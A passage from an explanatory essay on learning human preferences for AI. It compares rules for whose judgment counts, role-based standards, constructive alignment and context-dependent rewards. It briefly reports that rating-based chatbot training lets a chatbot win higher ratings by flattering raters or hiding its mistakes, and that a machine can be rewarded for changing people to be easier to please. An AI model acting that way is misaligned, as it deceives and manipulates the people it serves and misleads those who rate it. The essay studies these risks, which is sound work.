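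Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose judgment counts.

| Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| The person at the end | The same, and earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| The person as she would have been without the machine | The machine can't help her improve on that path, and may still influence her |
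| The person at each moment, if the machine leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | May prevent the machine from doing almost anything |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the machine less capable |
| One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version she could become, all of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | May allow only inaction |

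They suggest that common chatbot training resembles letting the person at the end decide, because raters judge a response after reading it. A chatbot can therefore get higher ratings by flattering the rater or hiding its mistakes.

This is the same question as whether to insure the farmer who would accept in spring and refuse in autumn, except that the machine may have caused the change. The machine also has to detect that her preference changed before it can apply any of the eight rules. The kidney study shows that a change is hard to tell from noise even with hundreds of answers per person.

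### Should machines aim at something else?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant. They think people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or health, and can't always trade these off on a single scale. In their view, an assistant should follow standards that suit its role, much as we expect a doctor or a lawyer to, and the people affected should agree on those standards. A good financial adviser would then warn a client about a risky fund even if her answers to a lottery task implied she would like it.

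This makes the assistant depend less on any one person's unstable answers, but developers still have to ask people which standards they would accept. Those answers may be unstable too, since the participants in the kidney study were also judging what is right.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, so developers should control how the systems do so. They propose limits on how a machine may act. For example, it may not create too much conflict between a person's short-term wants and her long-term values, and she should not later regret the result.

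They criticise the rule that every version of a person must approve, since doing nothing always satisfies it. But their own proposal still has the machine maximise an estimate of the person's "true experienced well-being", which nobody can observe directly. The machine must also measure several layers of preference to tell whether they conflict. It therefore still has to infer something hidden from changeable answers, and it has more hidden quantities to infer.

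### Learning a separate reward for each context

A machine can learn preferences even when they vary with the elicitation method. A developer could let the reward depend on the context, so that the woman who reverses her preferences has one reward when choosing between bets and another when pricing them. Chapman and colleagues' participants repeated both their buying prices and their selling prices fairly consistently, so a machine could learn both. Economists who treat preferences as summaries of choices might be content with this approach.

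But the machine then learns much less about new situations. Based on the Basel-Berlin figures, unlimited data from one task would give it an estimate that correlates at about 0.68 with a person's next score on that task, but at only 0.12 with her score on a different one. If it had to predict which of two people would take more risk, it would be right about 74% of the time on the familiar task and 54% on the new one. Even perfect knowledge of the trait that all the tasks share would raise the 0.12 correlation only to 0.28.

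A reward that may depend on anything can also fit a person's past choices without helping to predict later ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. Perhaps she prefers apples, but a sufficiently flexible utility function could also assign one to that exact sequence of purchases and zero to everything else. Both explanations fit what she did, but only the first helps predict what she will buy next time. The developer therefore has to decide in advance which differences in context the reward may depend on.

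How much this matters depends on the machine's job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. A program that picks songs can learn from the songs a person has skipped, because its next decision will be much like the last. An assistant that manages a person's savings, insurance and medical care will face decisions unlike any that person has answered questions about. Often no question will have been asked, so the assistant can't use the question's format to choose among the rewards it has inferred for that person.
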